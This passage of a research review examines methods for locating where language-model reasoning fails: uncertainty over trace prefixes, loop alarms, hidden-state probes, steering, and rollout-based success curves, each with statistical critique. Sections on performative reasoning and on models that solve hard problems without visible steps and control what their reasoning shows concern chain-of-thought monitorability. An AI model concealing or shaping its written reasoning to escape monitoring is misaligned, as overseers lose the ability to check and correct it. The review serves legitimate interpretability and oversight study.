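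Gemma4-31B on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, shows the committed pattern clearly. The score was 0.42 with 128 tokens, 0.43 with 256 and 0.37 with the whole trace. For Llama-3.1-8B on the MATH-500 competition problems, the score rose from 0.76 with 128 tokens to 0.82 with the whole trace.

Of 23 combinations of model and problem set, 14 showed committed failure and nine showed persistent uncertainty. Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 (all 14 committed cases and six of the nine persistent ones). In the other three, a prefix did better by about 0.002, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

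The success rate of 14 out of 14 is weaker evidence than it appears, because it was nearly guaranteed. A case counts as committed when its best prefix did better than the whole trace, which is also what the theory predicts for committed cases. Choosing the best of several prefixes also biases the comparison towards prefixes. If six independent comparisons were coin tosses, at least one would favour the prefix 98% of the time. The real prefixes overlap, which lowers that figure, but it would still be well above half.

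The size of the effect is a better guide. The best prefix improved PR-AUC by an average of 0.013 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.020) across the 14 committed cases, with more weight on the more precise ones. This is equivalent to a rise from 0.374 to 0.387. In most of these cases, a researcher who stopped reading at the commitment point would gain almost no accuracy, but could still save time if stopping early lost none.

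An early peak also doesn't prove that the model committed to anything. If the opening of a trace shows whether a problem is hard for the model, and most of the rest is routine calculation, averaging over the whole trace will dilute the useful part. The best prefix would then be short even if the model could still change course.

Length may still be a confound too. Failing models tend to write more, so the researchers removed everything after the final answer, but failed traces can also be longer before the answer. This difference can still affect the whole-trace measures, while using a fixed 400-token prefix avoids it for traces longer than 400 tokens.

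### When difficulty levels cancel out

Pooling difficulty levels can hide a pattern, as the results for Gemma4-31B on MATH-500 show. Across all the problems, no prefix did better than the whole trace. Thoria and colleagues then separated the benchmark's five difficulty levels, combining the two easiest. The table gives each prefix's PR-AUC minus that of the whole trace, so a positive number means the prefix did better.

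| Problems | 128 tokens | 256 | 400 | 512 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All levels | −0.011 | −0.031 | −0.036 | −0.033 | −0.001 |
| Levels 1–2 | +0.023 | +0.027 | +0.114 | +0.112 | 0.000 |
| Level 3 | +0.072 | +0.027 | +0.055 | +0.025 | −0.013 |
| Level 4 | +0.085 | +0.075 | +0.007 | +0.006 | +0.013 |
| Level 5 | +0.029 | −0.033 | +0.059 | +0.065 | −0.029 |

On the easiest problems, the first 400 tokens predicted failure better than the whole trace did, by 0.114. The interval runs from 0.012 to 0.265, so the effect could be tiny or large. At levels 3 to 5, every interval for a positive difference includes zero.

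Thoria and colleagues explain the overall result as two modes that cancel out, with committed failure on the easier problems and persistent uncertainty at level 5. But their figures for level 5 conflict. The difference is within 0.003 of zero in the text but +0.065 at 512 tokens in the table of results.

If the table is right, some prefix did better than the whole trace at every difficulty level, yet none did better overall. This could happen even without two modes, because harder problems tend to have longer traces and more failures, and the highest uncertainty in a trace tends to rise with its length. When all levels are together, the whole trace can help the classifier just by revealing which problems are hard, an advantage that mostly disappears within one level. With or without two modes, a researcher who saw only the averaged result would have concluded that early text has no special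 value for this model, when on easy problems it apparently does.

The choice also affects the headline count, because each separated level counts as its own case in the total of 23. Counting Gemma4-31B on MATH-500 as a single case changes the result to 17 of 20.

### What the two modes mean for majority voting

Researchers also vote on whole answers by sampling several and taking the most frequent one. As with single steps, a vote can't correct a mistake that most attempts share, but scattered mistakes do much less harm. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct and the wrong answers are spread evenly over ten values. The correct answer then wins a vote among 15 attempts outright about nine times in ten.

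Thoria and colleagues argue that in committed failures, the model takes the same wrong path on each attempt, so agreement between attempts looks like confidence. With persistent uncertainty, the attempts should disagree, which is a useful warning.

The test used 15 attempts per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Gemma4-31B was the example of committed failure, and Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B were the examples of persistent uncertainty. The results don't support the argument well. Agreement between attempts predicted failure with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 for all three models, even Gemma4-31B, for which it should have been misleading. Token uncertainty from a single attempt scored only about 0.42. Combining the two raised the score by 0.026 for Gemma4-31B, 0.035 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.045 for Qwen3.5-122B, although each gain could be due to chance. Under the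 theory, the gain should have been largest for Gemma4-31B, but it was the smallest.

Token uncertainty was more useful for deciding when voting is unnecessary. The researchers ranked questions by the model's confidence in a single attempt and skipped the vote on the most confident 30%. The skipped questions included none of the 20 on which the vote failed for Gemma4-31B, and about two of the 24 for Qwen3.5-9B. Skipping these votes saves computation for both models, but a difference of two questions is too small to show that the two failure modes need different treatment.

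Committed failure in the strict sense also has to be tested one problem at a time. The curve summarizes one attempt at each problem in a set, so it can't show whether a model would repeat the same mistake on a given problem.

### Turning a trace into a graph

Later steps in a trace often depend on statements made much earlier, but sentence labels and uncertainty curves treat the trace as a simple sequence. Berdoz and colleagues therefore convert traces from logic puzzles into graphs. Each node is a claim, such as the contents of one cell, and an arrow leads from each premise to the claim it supports. One language model extracts the claims and another identifies the arrows. A puzzle program then checks most of the claims exactly. The arrows are less reliable. The researchers checked 200 inferences by hand and found that 75.5% were fully correct and that most errors were missing premises.

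They use the graph to measure how focused the reasoning is. An imaginary quantity of flow starts out evenly divided among the claims that have no premises. At each claim it splits equally among the outgoing arrows until it reaches claims that lead nowhere. H is the entropy of the flow across all the claims. If the trace contains V claims and the solution needs at least C, efficiency is

η = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

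For example, suppose a trace has eight claims and the solution needs two. If the flow spreads evenly over all eight claims, H equals log 8 and η is 0. If the flow is as concentrated as an even spread over four claims, η is ½. If it is as concentrated as an even spread over two, η is 1. Repetition and abandoned side paths lower η.

The researchers applied this to 85 solved instances of Tents, a grid puzzle, from three open models. Efficiency barely correlated with the number of tokens (−0.05). Longer traces mainly contained more checking around the solution. Of two Qwen3 traces that solved the same instance, one was diffuse and the other focused, so a diffuse trace isn't necessarily a failed one.

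Graph size was more closely related to errors than efficiency was. The correlation with the share of correct claims was −0.67 for the number of claims, −0.58 for the number of tokens and +0.37 for efficiency. Berdoz and colleagues argue that size and token count mostly reflect how hard the puzzle is, since harder instances produce larger graphs. This is a reasonable argument for a measure that adjusts for size, but it also means researchers should compare any new measure with length on puzzles of equal difficulty.

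The researchers compared failed traces with 35 correct ones of matching puzzle sizes. The failed traces had 52% more claims and 57% lower efficiency, and their first wrong claim came 18% of the way down the graph, compared with 37% in the correct traces. They conclude that failing models reason more diffusely from early on. But there were only ten failed traces, all from one puzzle and spread over three models. As with other relative positions, anything that makes a graph deeper after the error also makes the error look earlier.

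### Loops

In a loop, the model keeps repeating itself and may never answer. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies this behavior with LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops. Its seven tasks include long division, square roots, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes, and the instructions tell the model to write out every step. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences of reasoning.

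| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before instruction and reasoning training | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops occurred in all kinds of models, while statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. Larger models didn't consistently loop less. These rates don't apply to ordinary problems. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Qwen3-8B looped on one in 30 problems (3.3%).

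Statement loops usually started when the model was stuck. It began a new attempt with a word such as "But" or "Wait", made no progress and tried again. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by their hidden states and found that a trace began to cycle through the same few groups before it repeated any sentence word for word, so a search for repeated text would detect the loop late. Once exact repetition began, entropy dropped almost to zero. A method that treats low entropy as a good sign, as GUARD does when it chooses among continuations, could mistake a loop for confident reasoning.

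The researchers used the earlier circling to predict statement loops. They trained a classifier on hidden states to give each sentence a score x for how much it resembles text inside a loop. They then kept a running total S:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

The reference value r is the average score in normal traces, and it is subtracted from each score before the score is added to the total. If r is 1 and the scores are 2, 2, 0 and 2, the total goes 1, 2, 1, 2. One high score has little effect, but a series of them pushes the total over the alarm threshold. The total has to stay above the threshold for several sentences to trigger the alarm.

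Across eight models, the alarm predicted 64% to 76% of loops, on average 36 to 51 sentences before the repetition began. It also went off in 24% to 34% of normal traces, which is a serious limitation where loops are rare. On SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, Qwen3-8B fell into statement loops 1.5% of the time. If the alarm performed there as it did on LoopBench, 1,000 traces would produce about ten correct warnings and 296 false ones. Automatically stopping every flagged trace would then do more harm than good, although a second check that takes little compute might make the alarm useful.

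### Problems without a clear answer

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) covers problems with definite answers, such as puzzles and mathematics, as well as questions without them. GPT-4.1 checked 192,212 traces from 18 sources, most of them open models, for 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, including checking a step, backtracking, managing goals, and judging one's own knowledge. It marked each element in each trace as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2).

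They also gave 30 everyday problems to people who thought aloud, and to 15 of the models. This produced 1,346 human traces and 450 model traces. Ten problems were well defined, ten asked for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten were open-ended case analyses.

Failure was easy to see in human traces, where the average score for logical coherence was 1.81 in correct traces and 1.02 in incorrect ones. The gap for models was only 0.18, so an incorrect model trace usually still reads as coherent, and judging each sentence by its plausibility misses many failures. Correct and incorrect model traces differed most clearly in checking. The average score for verifying steps was 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones, and for evaluating overall progress it was 1.06 and 0.46.

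These results agree with the single-model comparisons of Sourav and Balwani, in which wrong traces contained slightly less checking, but not with their comparison of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The gap is much larger here, but it may not come from failure itself. The wrong traces, about a fifth of the 450, probably came disproportionately from weaker models and from the less well-defined problems, where all the models checked less. Comparing one model's right and wrong traces on the same problem would remove both influences, but the researchers sampled only one trace per model and problem.

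They divided scores by the logarithm of trace length to correct for length, but this correction is mild. Doubling a trace from 1,000 to 2,000 characters lowers its score by only about 9% if the marked elements stay the same. A longer trace may still score higher simply because it has more room for each element to appear.

As the problems became less well defined, people paid more attention to their goals and to the limits of their knowledge, while models did less of both. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that training on problems with verifiable answers taught the models to check their work, so they check less when there is no answer to recompute. Model traces most often began by deriving things straight away, but the traces most likely to succeed first picked out the relevant facts.

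The researchers turned these successful orders into written guidance and added it to the prompt. For the five strongest models, accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points on poorly defined problems and by 18.8 points on dilemmas, where no option is fully satisfactory. The five weakest models lost 3.6 points on average across all problem types, and the average gain across all 15 models was 0.9 points.

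The gain on dilemmas is hard to interpret because these problems have no answer key. GPT-4.1 judged each response against a reference answer written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the guidance. Following the guidance could have made the responses more like the reference answers without improving the reasoning. Human judges who didn't know which responses came from guided models could determine whether the reasoning improved.

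## Following the reasoning inside the network

Incorrect traces often read almost as coherently as correct ones, so researchers also look for signs of failure in the model's hidden states. They compare how these states change during successful and failed attempts, and test whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning.

### Recording a path of hidden states

A researcher has the model solve a problem and saves the text, then runs that text through the network again and stores the hidden states. The second pass gives the same states as the first, because the states at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that several of these studies use, produces 33 hidden states per token, one for the token itself and one from each of the model's 32 layers. Each state is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so a text of 3,000 tokens yields about 400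 million numbers. Researchers usually keep only certain layers and positions, such as the last token of each step.

The choice of layer and the choice of token position both affect the result. Early layers mainly represent the current token, while the last layers prepare the prediction of the next one. The state at the end of a step can carry what the model has worked out so far, but it also depends on whether the step ends in a full stop, a line break or a digit, so it helps to compare steps that end in the same kind of token.

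Two measures show how far the state moves from one step to the next. For vectors a and b,

Euclidean distance = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Euclidean distance measures how far a vector moves, and cosine distance measures how much its direction changes. From (3, 4) to (6, 8), the Euclidean distance is 5 and the cosine distance is 0, because the vector gets longer but keeps its direction. From (3, 4) to (−4, 3), the Euclidean distance is about 7.07 and the cosine distance is 1, because the two vectors are at right angles.

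A simple probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, such as the probability that the final answer will be wrong. With 4,096 weights, it can almost always separate 1,000 traces perfectly, even if the labels "correct" and "incorrect" are random. High accuracy on the training problems is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a real pattern, and researchers have to test it on held-out problems. If they sampled several attempts per problem, all the attempts at one problem must go in the same set, either training or test.

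Papers often show hidden states as coloured clusters on a two-dimensional plot, which can mislead readers. At most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance from one another, whereas 4,097 points can in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Any flat picture therefore distorts most of the distances. The popular method t-SNE tries to keep close neighbours together but preserves larger distances less well, so the size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters may mean little. Researchers can use the plots to get ideas, but they have to check those ideas in the full space.

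### Regions for each step

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, tested three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the grade-school problems of GSM8K (7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing) and the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. One version was trained only to predict text, another was also trained to follow instructions, and the third was trained on the traces of a reasoning model. The researchers prompted each model to label its steps "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and to put a marker before the final answer. They recorded the hidden state just before each label and the answer marker.

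Sun and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish each of these positions from the others. The probe for step 1 was over 99% accurate at every layer, and the probe for step 2 reached that level by layer 2. For step 5, accuracy started between 58% and 77%, depending on the version, and passed 90% only after layer 6. Probes trained on one version mostly worked on the other two. They conclude that the states record how far the reasoning has progressed, and that reasoning training mostly preserves this organisation.

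Some positions are easy to recognise for other reasons. The position before "Step 1" usually comes straight after the prompt, and the position before "Step 4" comes after three numbered labels. To check whether the labels explained the result, the researchers removed the formatting instructions and applied the same probes at paragraph breaks and similar boundaries. The best layers still reached 83% to 93%.

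These accuracies may be less impressive than they look. If the six positions (five steps and the answer marker) were equally common, a probe that always output "no" would be right 83% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored only 59%, but that doesn't rule out this concern, because the training gave both classes equal weight, which pushes an uninformed probe towards 50%. It would be more informative to report how often each probe detects its own step and how often it falsely detects that step elsewhere.

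### Where correct and incorrect attempts part

Sun and colleagues next compared how far the final-layer state moved between steps in correct and incorrect solutions. The table gives the average distances for the instruction-following version on GSM8K.

| Transition | Correct | Incorrect | Euclidean difference | Cosine difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.11 | 169.83 | −0.28 | about 0 |
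| Second-last step to last | 79.91 | 75.65 | −4.26 | −0.02 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.01 | 101.62 | −13.39 | −0.06 |

Incorrect attempts moved about 5% less than correct ones between the last two steps and 12% less on the way to the answer. The 95% intervals for correct and incorrect attempts don't overlap at either transition. Solutions with exactly four steps show a similar pattern, so the number of steps can't explain all of the difference.

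The researchers say that correct and incorrect attempts follow similar paths at first. Equal distances don't establish this, because two paths of the same length can end far apart. Better evidence comes from classifiers trained to predict whether the answer would be right. With only the early steps, their AUROC averaged 0.61 to 0.63 across layers, so the early states contain only a little information about the outcome. With the late steps, it averaged 0.83 and peaked at 0.87 in layer 29. This is consistent with the evidence that first errors come early in the text, because an early mistake can affect these measures only later.

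To see whether the classifier was just reading length, Sun and colleagues compared it with simpler predictors, averaging over three random seeds.

| Information used | Best AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Number of steps | 0.649 |
| Token probabilities at step boundaries | 0.765 |
| Late-step hidden states | 0.852 |
| Late-step hidden states, balanced for length | 0.847 |

Length therefore accounts for little of the signal. The late features include the state just before the answer marker, when every step has already been written, although the paper calls this mid-reasoning prediction. The classifier can flag a completed solution that is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't locate the step that made it wrong.

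The results also do not support the researchers' claim that the path predicts correctness better than the end point does. In their averages across seeds, the state before the answer marker scored 0.859 alone and 0.853 when they added the movement during the last transition.

The classifier also transferred poorly. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500, to 0.64 on MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects), and to 0.60 on GSM8K without the fixed step format. The last drop is the most worrying because the problems came from the same benchmark and only the format had changed.

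### Pushing an attempt back on course

If the hidden states direct the reasoning, changing them should change the outcome. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model writes. Sun and colleagues averaged the states of correct solutions at each step to get an "ideal" path. When a new attempt strayed too far from this path, they pushed its state partway back.

Accuracy rose from 75.44% to 83.04% on problems that the model had originally solved in six steps and from 67.69% to 75.38% on seven-step problems, with little change on shorter ones. The gains are promising but rest on few problems, since the percentages match 13 more correct answers out of 171 and five more out of 65. The paper also doesn't report a comparison with pushes of the same size in random directions, which would show whether the direction of the ideal path matters.

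Another test suggests that failures are much easier to detect than to repair. It used the correctness classifier to decide when to interrupt the model. Adding "Wait, let me double check" before every final answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 percentage points, while adding it only to the 12.3% of attempts that the classifier flagged lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Prompting the model to write another numbered step in the flagged attempts worked a little better. This corrected 26 of the 90 wrong answers among them but made 14 right answers wrong, a net gain of 12 answers out of 1,319.

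### Movement from token to token

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured movement at every token instead of every step. They calculated how far each layer's state moves from the previous token, and gave more weight to the layers that change the state most at the current token. For example, if three layers change the state by 1, 2 and 3 units, their weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the states in these layers have moved 10, 10 and 20 units since the previous token, the weighted movement is 16.7. The trace's score is the average over all tokens, and calculating it requires no training.

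In reasoning models, correct attempts moved more than incorrect ones, mostly near the end of the trace. This agrees with the late differences that Sun and colleagues found. But the score often predicted correctness no better than the token count did, since shorter traces were more likely to be right. The table gives AUROCs for five reasoning models on MATH-500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

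| Model | MATH-500, movement | MATH-500, token count | GPQA, movement | GPQA, token count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The movement score still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B traces of similar length, so it isn't merely a substitute for length. But it worked badly for models without reasoning training. For the instruction-following Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the combination that Sun and colleagues studied, its AUROC was 0.54. Without the layer weights it was 0.39, which means that correct attempts tended to move less. Even for one model and one set of problems, whether correct attempts move more depends on which positions and layers the researcher measures.

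One of their experiments also shows how an average can hide a change. When they put a complete worked solution in the prompt, the movement score fell among both correct and incorrect attempts. But the overall average stayed near its original value, because more attempts were correct and correct attempts score higher.

### A claim about larger models

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compared two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on law, science, code and mathematics. The main measure is the number of independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation among hidden states. For law, this number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, while for mathematics it was 501 in both. Anderson concludes that scale reorganises legal reasoning into a compact form and leaves mathematical reasoning unchanged.

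The numbers don't support this well. According to the methods section, the measure uses the state at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, so it describes how the model represents the questions. The figure of 501 also appears in three of the eight conditions, each time with a ratio of 9.82 to a similar measure within single traces, which implies a within-trace figure of 51. A program might return 501 and 51 if it calculated only 500 and 50 directions and never reached 95%. If so, the measure appears not to change in mathematics only because it hit the calculation's upper limit. The low figures for code (115 and 92) partly reflect the small sample, since 164 problems can't vary in more than 163 directions.

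Anderson also reports that the path zigzags, with a cosine of about −0.4 between one movement and the next in every condition. But unrelated states would give about −0.5. If the states a, b and c are independent, the movements b − a and c − b share only b, with opposite signs. Their expected product is therefore minus the variance, while each movement's expected squared length is twice the variance. The zigzag may thus show little more than that successive tokens differ. The study also doesn't compare correct with incorrect attempts, so it can't help find where reasoning fails.

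### What else a probe could be reading

Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and solves 90, then attempts 100 hard ones and solves 20. A probe that detects only whether a problem is hard has no information about what happened in a particular attempt, but it still predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.85. This is because 80 of the 90 failures are on hard problems and 90 of the 110 successes are on easy ones. Across all pairs of one failure and one success, the probe ranks 73% correctly and ties on another 25%, with each tie counting as half.

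This is close to what Sun and colleagues achieved with hidden states. GSM8K problems vary less in difficulty than the ones in this example, so difficulty probably doesn't explain their whole result. But they always took the most probable token, so they had only one attempt per problem and couldn't distinguish a hard problem from a bad attempt.

The best control is to calculate the AUROC separately for each problem that has both successes and failures. When there are too few attempts per problem, the researcher can calculate it within each complexity level instead. A probe that scores 0.85 overall but 0.5 within every level is only detecting how difficult the problem is.

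A length-only baseline is also essential. For a warning before the answer, it should use only the length so far, because nobody knows the final length yet. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had to separate the effects of failure and length in agents' long conversations. Failed conversations had more turns because the agents retried and stalled, and longer paths of hidden states tend to bend and spread out more whether or not the conversation succeeds. They therefore took one hidden state per turn and compared conversations at the same turn. This helps, but only the long conversations remain at late turns, and most of those are failing.

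Researchers can test whether a probe depends on answer format by changing the format and retesting the same probe. They should also check how its labels were made. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) trained a probe on how models react to a planted mistake, and at first it was 99.9% accurate. The labels came from a keyword rule that looked partly for words like "wait", which also occurred in some of the planted text. With labels from a language-model judge, the same kind of probe on the same hidden states was 75.0% accurate.

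### Answers that come before the reasoning

Hidden states can also show whether the written trace reflects the computation behind the answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes studies of the whole trace from studies of single steps. A trace can matter to the answer even if many of its steps don't.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied whole traces from two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and gpt-oss-120b. They used two multiple-choice tests, a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and the much harder GPQA Diamond. At points throughout each trace they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

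- A probe read the hidden states of all the tokens so far. (Probes that read a single token did little better than guessing.)
- The researchers cut the trace short and made the model answer at once.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it had settled on, if any.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA, the probe, the forced answers and the text reader all started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose during a trace.

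| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through the four options three times. The probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90% from the first step. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. In a question about Python, the probe's prediction was the answer for an old version of the language until step 38, when the model identified the difference between versions and both the text and the prediction changed.

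Part of the early gap on MMLU arises because the probe always has to give an answer, while the text reader could reply that the trace hadn't settled on one. The probe may also be detecting a good first guess rather than a final decision. However, the probe's confidence closely matched its accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU whenever the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the original performance with 68% fewer tokens, so the remaining text did little to improve most of those answers.

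How hard a question is depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, a probe on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. One model may therefore need its trace to answer questions that another could answer largely without one.

The text reflects the model's confidence to some extent, even when the answer comes early. In traces where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, the model changed course, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the others. The paper's abstract says these moments occur "almost exclusively" where the model's confidence shifts a lot, but a twofold difference doesn't support so strong a claim. The moments also didn't line up reliably with changes in the probe's prediction. An expression of doubt is therefore some evidence of real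 uncertainty, but it doesn't show when the uncertainty arose.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. The model's answer often changed from a passing guess to a stable choice within a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps left the answer's probability unchanged. Cutting the trace at this boundary shortened it by up to 55% with little effect on performance. Thoria and colleagues use "commitment point" differently, for the point where uncertainty best predicts failure.

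### How much single steps matter

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the influence of single steps in three small models without reasoning training. They inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and compared the model's preference for the right answer with its preference after the intact trace. If D is the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival, the influence of the step is

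100 × (D before − D after) / |D before|

If the error reduces the lead from 4 to 1, the influence is 75. If the lead instead grows to 6, the influence is −50, so the error made the model more confident in the right answer.

Ye and colleagues report that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the trace and then fades, but their table of peaks shows a wider range.

| Task | Steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
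| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school problems | 8 | step 6 | step 5 | step 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | step 11 | step 11 | step 9 |
| Logic with invented categories | 16 | step 16 | step 16 | step 11 |

The peaks fall between 63% and 100% of the way through the trace, and only three of the nine are between 70% and 85%. In two cases the last step had the most influence, so no decay could follow. Deleting the rest of the trace also mixes the effect of an error with the effect of missing steps. The results are better evidence that influence varies along a trace than that it fades at a fixed point.

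The differences between models are clearer. All three were at least 99% accurate on the logic task, but average influence was 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder, 20.6 for Llama and −52.5 for Gemma. Ye and colleagues take the negative value to mean that Gemma already had its answer and the trace interfered with it. The wording of the errors may also have contributed, because changing "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus" could make "False" a more likely answer whether or not the model was following the argument.

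They also describe a gap between what Gemma represents and what it uses. On the bracket task, a probe read the current nesting depth from Gemma's hidden states with 82.0% accuracy, even though the model solved none of the problems. But each step of the trace includes the depth, as in "depth 2", and the probe read the hidden state at the end of that step, so it could have been picking up a number already in the text. To show that the model had computed the depth internally, the researchers would have to leave the number out of the trace.

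Jia and Mu tested whether the influence of written steps depends on a problem's difficulty. They took problems that a model had solved, changed one step to make it wrong, removed the steps after it and had the model continue. Gemma 2 9B then answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Within MMLU, where the format was constant, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a set called global facts.

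When people checked a random sample, they found that the model had followed the planted error in 0%, 15% and 24% of cases on the three benchmarks. The automatic labels therefore overstate the rate on the hardest benchmark, but the order of the three stays the same. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which had reasoning training, followed planted errors much less often, in 16.8% of cases even on BIG-Bench Hard.

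The simplest explanation for Jia and Mu's figures is that models rely more on their written steps as problems get harder, which agrees with the contrast between MMLU and GPQA. Models could also be worse at detecting and correcting mistakes on problems near the limit of their ability. Under either explanation, a wrong sentence is more likely to affect the answer on a hard problem than on an easy one. This is encouraging for mapping failures from text, since most failures occur on hard problems.

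### Hard problems without written steps

One generation of models may need written reasoning for a problem that the next can solve without it. In the running-sum tests of 2025, even very large models could handle only a few words at once without written reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

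An OpenAI study from November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* by Wang and colleagues, found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If that continues, better base models will do more of their reasoning between the written steps, whatever developers do in later training.

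A map based only on a model's written reasoning still describes its behaviour, but it can miss the step where the reasoning failed. In the algebra trace, the model wrote out the expansion of a bracket and got a sign wrong. A stronger model might make the same mistake without writing out the expansion, and write only "x = 28". The first error in its trace would be the answer, so a researcher sorting errors by type would miss the sign mistake.

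A trace may also contain a clear error that had no effect because the model had already settled on its answer. Researchers can check for this without reading hidden states by cutting the trace short after each step and asking for an answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer just before the first wrong sentence as it does at the end, that sentence probably isn't where the failure began.

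## Testing whether the suspected step caused the failure

A wrong step in a failed trace may not have caused the failure, since the model may have corrected it later or already been heading for a wrong answer. To test this, researchers sample rollouts from several points in the trace and measure how often the rollouts still reach the right answer.

### The success rate after each step

Suppose a model works through a problem in five steps and gets it wrong. A researcher keeps only step 1, samples about 50 rollouts from there and records the share that succeed. The researcher then repeats this from the end of each later step. The success rates are 0.72, 0.70, 0.68, 0.11 and 0.09. The plot of these rates in order is a prefix success curve, which drops at step 4.

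An estimate from n rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.065 for a rate near 0.7 and 50 rollouts. The fall of 0.57 at step 4 is about seven times the standard error of the difference, so it is too large to be sampling noise. The earlier changes of 0.02 are well within the noise. Detecting a change of 0.02 at two standard errors would take about 4,200 rollouts per prefix.

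In a longer trace, the largest fall may be noise. If the true rate stayed at 0.7 for 50 steps, the largest apparent fall between neighbouring steps would typically be about 0.2. So after picking a step, the researcher should sample fresh rollouts on both sides of it.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) calls the success rate of a prefix its potential, and proves that it rises on average along traces that end correctly. By the same reasoning, it falls on average along traces that fail. Suppose the rate is 0.5, and the next step is equally likely to change it to 0.9 or 0.1. Over all attempts, the average stays at 0.5. But nine in ten successful attempts took the step to 0.9, so the rate after that step averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for successful attempts and 0.18 for failed ones. If a model often solves a problem, any failed trace on it has to lose its chance of success somewhere.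 The researcher needs to find out whether that chance disappears at one step or gradually.

This test only works on problems from the mixed-success band, which the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time from the start, 50 rollouts will usually include one success or none, so no step can cause a visible drop. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* identified recoverable failures with the same test, but at only one prefix, the last valid segment.

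Researchers can also record which wrong answers the rollouts give. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) does this for open models on four benchmarks, and includes a trace in which most rollouts from earlier points end in 12 and most from later points end in 18. Entropy alone can fail to show such a switch, because an 80% to 20% split between two answers has the same entropy as a 20% to 80% split.

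### Binary search over prefixes

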